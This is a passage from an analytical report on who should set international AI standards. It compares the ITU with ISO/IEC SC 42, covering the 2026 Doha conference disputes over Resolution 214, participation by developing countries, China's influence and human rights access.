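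That month the UN General Assembly approved the 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it (AP, 2026). In September President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

The United States has treated the ITU differently. In November 2025 it nominated Bogdan-Martin for re-election and called itself a "strong supporter of the ITU" in a note included in ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2025). Roth told Congress in *Written Statement of Arielle Roth* (2026) that she then went to the ITU Council in Geneva to campaign for Bogdan-Martin and for an American seat on the Council. Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin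 for second term as secretary-general* (2026). The United States and China both won Council seats.

Roth said the support was meant to keep the ITU "anchored in transparency and its core technical mission". The candidate had a broader programme, promising to "lead global dialogues on AI" in order to connect people who are still offline, and to make the ITU the global hub for public-private work on emerging technology. An American leader gives Washington influence over how the agency is run, but member states decide what it may do.

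### Resolution 214 and the Doha conference

The ITU's main text on AI, Resolution 214, came from the countries that now worry most about the ITU's expansion. In 2022 the United States and Canada sent one proposal to the ITU's conference in Bucharest, and European governments sent another. The resolution merged the two, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, which the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski wrote for CircleID a week before the Doha conference.

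Governments gave ITU a narrow mandate on AI. In *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, they told the agency to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", to use AI to make networks more efficient, and to encourage networks on which others can run AI. The resolution mentions standards only in a passage on what other organisations produce, which names the ISO/IEC joint committee to which SC 42 belongs. It doesn't mention governance, regulation or ethics, and so neither authorises nor forbids work on them. ITU has since done a fair amount of work in these areas. In its March 2026 report to the Council, it made "Standards and Policy" one of the three pillars of its AI activities.

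Six proposals to revise the resolution reached the Doha conference. They came from the United States, the African Telecommunications Union, the European postal and telecommunications conference (CEPT), Australia, the Arab states, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. Rutkowski described all but the American one as modest. On his account, the US text would rename the technology "super intelligence", drop passages about members' shared concerns, and bar the ITU from any work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics. ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) lists the document he cites, posted on 25 October, but doesn't give its subject, so Rutkowski is the only source for this description.

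The change of name comes from an order Trump signed in late September, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some American agencies were still using "AI" in December. The new term would have seriously distorted the meaning of a resolution, because AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A literal reader could have concluded that the ITU's mandate no longer covered the ordinary machine learning used to manage a phone network.

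The reported ban would have mattered more. JPEG AI and the tools for 5G networks could have continued, but the ITU would probably have had to drop its course for officials drafting AI governance plans. Its place in the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue would have been hard to defend. It is less clear whether work on a security standard for AI agents could have continued, because engineers would write the standard but regulators might cite it.

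In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States had already asked for no change to the ITU's founding treaties, arguing that members could adjust the agency's policies more efficiently by revising resolutions. It could use the same argument against states that wanted to widen the ITU's powers by amending the treaties.

European governments agreed with part of this. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) called for an ITU that keeps to its mandate and avoids duplicating other bodies' work, and opposed new talks on its telecommunications treaty. But it also backed the ITU's work with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric" AI, and called for digital standards based on human rights. A ban on ethics work would conflict with both positions. Those behind the 2022 text still wanted a limited ITU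 in 2026, but they disagreed about what it should do within those limits.

The dispute also gives some support to the claim that votes by states invite politics, though in this case the politics came from the government that most wants technical work left to engineers.

The conference ended on 27 November. Representatives of 179 states attended and 158 signed its decisions, the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that delegates agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, to help developing countries build skills, and to support "international AI standards and best practices for more efficient, resilient" communication technologies. That wording gives the ITU's standards work an explicit place, which Resolution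 214 did not, but it still ties the standards to communications and does not appear to give the ITU a mandate to write standards for hospitals or banks.

Gibson's summary does not mention Resolution 214, and CircleID reported that the provisional Final Acts are open only to authorised ITU users. The public record therefore does not show whether governments amended the resolution, or whether any part of the American ban survived in a softer form. The summary's use of "AI" suggests that the new name did not catch on, although the ITU's press office might have written "AI" whatever the delegates had decided. CircleID found that the closing announcement also left out how the conference had settled the proposals about internet governance, so it is hard to check Alexander's judgment, made a week before the end, that those disputes were fading.

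## What the evidence says on the disputed points

### Do poorer states have more influence at the ITU?

The ITU's supporters expect its near-universal membership to give developing countries more say than they have in ISO and IEC. Supporters of ISO and IEC reply that these bodies also work by "one country one vote", as Diab, SC 42's chair, put it in a 2024 presentation. They add that the experts who write the drafts matter more than the final votes.

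SC 42 has gained slightly more observers than participating countries since 2020. ISO listed 31 participating countries and 16 observers in December 2020, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) counted 39 and 26. Observers can comment on drafts but don't appoint experts to write them. Neither count shows how many of the countries are rich or poor.

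The best figures on leadership come from *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), for which the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, compiled data from two decades of annual reports and archived web pages. In 2023, members of the OECD, most of them rich countries, held 84% of the posts running ISO's committees and working groups. China held most of the rest. All other countries together held 4.5%, up from 1% in 1998 but flat for the past decade. At the IEC, these other countries held about 1% of committee secretariats.

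These figures cover all of ISO and IEC's work, so SC 42 could be more open than the average. The Bureau of Indian Standards, for example, records that an Indian expert edited one of SC 42's data standards. But India held only 24 leadership posts across ISO in 2024, and none at the IEC.

ITU-T spreads its posts more widely, but the people who hold them don't always attend meetings. A report that ITU (2025) prepared for its standards advisory group lists 21 absences by study group vice-chairs between July 2024 and April 2025. The absentees, one of whom was on maternity leave, came from 12 countries, including Uzbekistan, Rwanda, Zambia and Ghana. None came from western Europe, North America or China. The report doesn't give the total number of vice-chairs, so it doesn't show how common absence is, but it suggests that getting a post at the ITU is easier than finding the time and money to do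 the job.

According to the same report, delegates from developing countries asked for 162 travel fellowships in the first four months of 2025, and the ITU awarded 71. The ITU also had 26 regional groups, which let countries prepare positions closer to home. Eight of the groups were for Africa. None of the 26 belonged to Study Group 21, where much of the ITU's AI work takes place. Language is another barrier. *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), notes that most of the ITU's detailed drafting takes place in English without interpretation.

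The case for the ITU is weakest on the question of who writes the drafts. Klotz (2023) catalogued almost 50,000 contributions to ITU standards work by more than 800 governments, companies and other participants between 2000 and 2022, in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* The five participants that Klotz singles out as especially active are all Chinese: Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. The United States Studies Centre cites a study in which Chinese companies' share of yearly contributions rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021. Most of this work concerns telecommunications, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI alone.

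Votes haven't always helped poorer states either. African countries make up more than a quarter of the ITU's members. But in Doha in November 2026, Zimbabwe's Cosmas Zavazava lost the post of development director to an Estonian, which left no African among the five elected officials, as Alexander reports. In January 2026, South Africa had submitted a paper to the ITU's standards advisory group, *Contribution on Participation in Plenary Deliberations and Decision-Making by Developing Countries* (2026). Only account holders can read the text, but the title suggests that at least one large African state saw a problem.

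The ITU therefore gives poorer states more formal power than ISO and IEC do, and more help using it, but there is much less evidence that these states get their own ideas into the standards. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) gives examples of what they might propose, such as standards work on AI for places with poor internet connections. Settling the question would require tracing whose proposals survive into finished AI standards at the ITU, ISO and IEC, but ISO and IEC don't publish the votes or proposals needed for this.

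### Is China's activity a threat?

Some people fear that China will use international bodies, especially the ITU, to make its technology, including surveillance technology, the world's default. Sceptics expect other members to block the worst proposals and companies to ignore any that get through. Two episodes from 2019 started much of this argument.

In December of that year the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance in cities and vehicles. The worry was that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, so the companies could write the rules for their own export markets. It is unclear from public evidence how many of these drafts became Recommendations, or whether any government outside China then required one, so the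 episode shows only what the companies wanted.

In the second episode, as Klotz describes, Huawei, China Mobile and China Unicom worked with China's industry ministry to propose "New IP" at the ITU in September 2019. It would have replaced the basic protocol that carries data across the internet. Critics said the design would give governments more control over what people do online. Oxford Information Labs described it as incompatible with the existing system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the current protocol, told the ITU in 2020 that it saw no need for a new one, and European governments objected too. The ITU never adopted New IP, although Huawei promoted related ideas under other names.

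The New IP proposal failed while a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, was the ITU's secretary-general, which is good evidence that holding the post isn't enough to get a proposal adopted. But it failed because well-funded opponents noticed it and showed up to argue against it. A draft that looks routine, such as one on video storage, might not get the same attention.

Concern about China's influence in the ITU rests mainly on how much China participates. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank, said China sent the largest delegations to ITU study groups and flooded them with proposals to win market share for Chinese companies. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study ordered by Congress, found that China dominated ITU-T in both proposals and leadership posts, and that no country was as dominant in ISO. The study also said that many of the ITU openings China took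 were uncontested, and that it remained mostly unknown whether the resulting standards shut out other countries' interests. Exovera included these qualifications even though it belongs to an American defence contractor and might have been expected to favour the more alarming reading.

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, looked for evidence of Chinese manipulation. They read 15 submissions to the US government from American companies and industry associations. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned the concern. Private conversations with standards professionals also suggested that such cases were uncommon. The sample is small, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China. They also mention a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese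 participants at two telecoms meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal.

They attribute the volume partly to subsidies that Chinese authorities pay companies for each proposal, which encourage weak submissions. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) criticises American security officials for treating a rising count of Chinese submissions as proof of rising influence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that Chinese companies coordinated over 5G but considers this an exception, because they had a technical lead there.

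Sheehan and Feldgoise's final argument is that standards are voluntary, so industry ignores bad ones. This argument is strong for a chipmaker in California but weaker for a country whose government writes ITU Recommendations into law, which Klotz says happens often. Poor standards can also matter because, as Sheehan and Feldgoise themselves note, China can pass a domestic standard through the ITU, call it international, and then require foreign companies in China to follow it without obviously breaching trade rules.

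China is also very active in the bodies that Western governments prefer. Its leadership posts in ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-highest total, and by 2024 it took part in 763 ISO committees, more than any of the major Western powers. The United States Studies Centre found that China held fewer posts than expected from its patents and scientific papers, while European countries held more, although subsidies may inflate the Chinese patent count. It found no capture of ISO or IEC so far, but regarded ITU-T as a weaker institution. Moving AI standards from the ITU to ISO would therefore put them under stronger procedures, but China would still have a large role in setting them.

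More recent records fit this picture. Of the four organisations that joined ITU-T as full company members between July 2024 and March 2025, three were Chinese companies in the car industry. In May 2025 China Telecom, ZTE and the industry ministry jointly submitted a paper on carrying out the ITU's AI resolution, according to ITU (2025). At the same meeting, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom submitted a paper on getting industry more involved in ITU-T. The second paper is probably the more useful response, because Sheehan and Feldgoise report that Western companies have been leaving, and each departure makes the remaining Chinese companies more dominant.

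Testing the threat properly would require a list of Chinese-drafted AI Recommendations, the governments that require them and the products that follow them. Both camps repeatedly cite counts of proposals, which don't provide this information.

### Which route protects human rights better?

Supporters of the UN route can point out that states have binding human rights obligations and companies mostly don't. OHCHR says these obligations apply when a government takes part in standards work, and that a government must disregard a standard that conflicts with them. Supporters of ISO and IEC expect UN leadership to protect rights less well in practice, because many of the governments with a say at the ITU restrict speech and watch their citizens closely.

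OHCHR based its report on a consultation with experts in Geneva and on written submissions. It criticised both routes:

| Obstacle for a civil society group | ITU-T | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can keep it out | Its own government can object to its membership | The national standards body controls access |
| Who dominates the room | Governments and large companies | Large companies, mostly from richer countries |
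| Working papers | Mostly for account holders | Mostly for account holders |
| The finished standard | Free | Usually for sale |

Some groups get into the ITU by joining a government's delegation. OHCHR notes that this stops working once the group and the government disagree, which is when an independent voice matters most. At ISO and IEC, access depends heavily on the country. A British privacy group can apply to join a committee at BSI, but a Chinese one would have to go through a government agency.

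Paywalls matter most when a law relies on the standard, and OHCHR says such standards should be free. The EU's Court of Justice moved in that direction in March 2024, when it ruled that the European Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards on toy safety because they formed part of EU law.

OHCHR praises the openness of two internet organizations that publish their working documents, the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium, but not that of the ITU or ISO and IEC. Staff of Article 19, a free-expression group based in London, helped start a research group on human rights and internet protocols alongside the IETF. Still, openness hasn't made these two organizations representative. In figures from 2021, 38.9% of participants at IETF meetings came from the United States, and the web consortium had nobody from Africa or from Central or South America on those of its bodies for which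 it publishes data.

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, rights groups and investors, is more concerned with what the standards contain. In *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025), it objects that some AI standards tell companies to follow "applicable legal requirements" when they could refer to international human rights law. A company could then sell the same face-matching system in two countries and meet the standard in both, even if only one country's laws protected people against a false match. The group calls the Seoul Statement's commitment on human rights "an important first step" and asks for human rights checks by governments, companies and standards bodies.

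The ITU replies that it works closely with OHCHR and aims to build privacy, accessibility and non-discrimination into its standards. Its 2025 report to the advisory group lists 16 human rights events and papers, nearly all of them meetings. The report also mentions more substantial technical work in Study Group 17 on methods for analysing personal data without exposing it, but it doesn't describe a routine human rights check on new Recommendations.

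ISO and IEC emphasise consensus and broad participation. The IEC's head, Philippe Metzger, says on the AI for Good website that their consensus process means standards reflect "global involvement". The organisations ISO lists as working with SC 42 include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, UNESCO and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group. They can read documents and argue for changes but can't vote. This is still an advantage over ITU-T, where OHCHR found only a few civil society groups on the study groups' membership lists.

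ISO and IEC are somewhat more accessible to groups in countries with open standards bodies, while the ITU is more accessible to anyone who just wants to read the finished standards. The most important evidence, on whether either side's standards lead to fewer abuses, doesn't exist yet. OHCHR found that nobody systematically monitors how standards affect human rights after publication.

### Does anyone need to lead?

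*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from the history of other international regimes. A single institution has more political weight, and members save money by attending one set of meetings, which would help small countries in particular. But it may be slow, and if governments design it badly, they may be stuck with it. The paper concludes that a bad central body could be worse than having several. It covers AI governance as a whole, but the same trade-off applies to standards.

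If one body led, SC 42 would be the obvious candidate for general AI standards, given its published work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* credits it with legitimacy and experience but says most of its members lack deep expertise in AI. The paper proposes, among other things, that the government institutes that test advanced models contribute through their national standards bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites another researcher's argument that these institutes could write measurement and management standards faster than SC 42, though other countries might see them as less legitimate. Only a few governments, most of them rich, run such institutes, so having them write standards would be the worst option for the states that want the ITU to lead.

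The current system resembles a network of bodies. Klotz judges that the main digital standards organisations overlap in places but largely complement each other. JPEG AI, an image compression standard, shows how well this can work. The JPEG committee has belonged to both ISO/IEC and the ITU since the 1980s. In 2022 it asked for proposals, tested them on a common set of images and built on the best. A single group of experts wrote the text. ISO and IEC published its core part in 2025 as ISO/IEC 6048-1, and ITU-T has the same text as Recommendation T.840.1. Each organisation used its own approval process, so none of them had to lead.

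JPEG AI was an easy case in that engineers can measure file size and picture quality, and everyone gains from a common format. A standard on fair lending has no equivalent test, and governments disagree about what fairness requires. The joint procedure would still spare people from reading two texts, but it couldn't resolve that disagreement.

ITU-T and ISO/IEC have no joint text on "big data", and they define the term differently. ITU-T's Recommendation Y.3600 (2015) defines it as a "paradigm", meaning a way of collecting and analysing large and varied datasets. ISO/IEC 20546, which SC 42 took over and published in 2019, uses the term for the datasets themselves. In 2020 each side published its own reference architecture for big data systems. A ministry that buys such a system has to decide which vocabulary its contract uses, and a supplier that sells to two ministries may need both.

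The remaining option is a UN coordinator that writes no standards itself, as the UN advisory body proposed in 2024. The nearest working example is a group on AI and multimedia authenticity, which the ITU convenes with ISO and IEC. It has met monthly since September 2024 to map existing standards for detecting deepfakes and tracing the origin of images, and to identify gaps. Adobe, the Chinese research institute CAICT and the human rights group WITNESS take part, so it is more open than most drafting committees. The standards bodies then decide whether to fill the gaps.

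A coordinator like this would probably have noticed the two big data projects early. It could have suggested a joint text, but it could not have made either committee stop.
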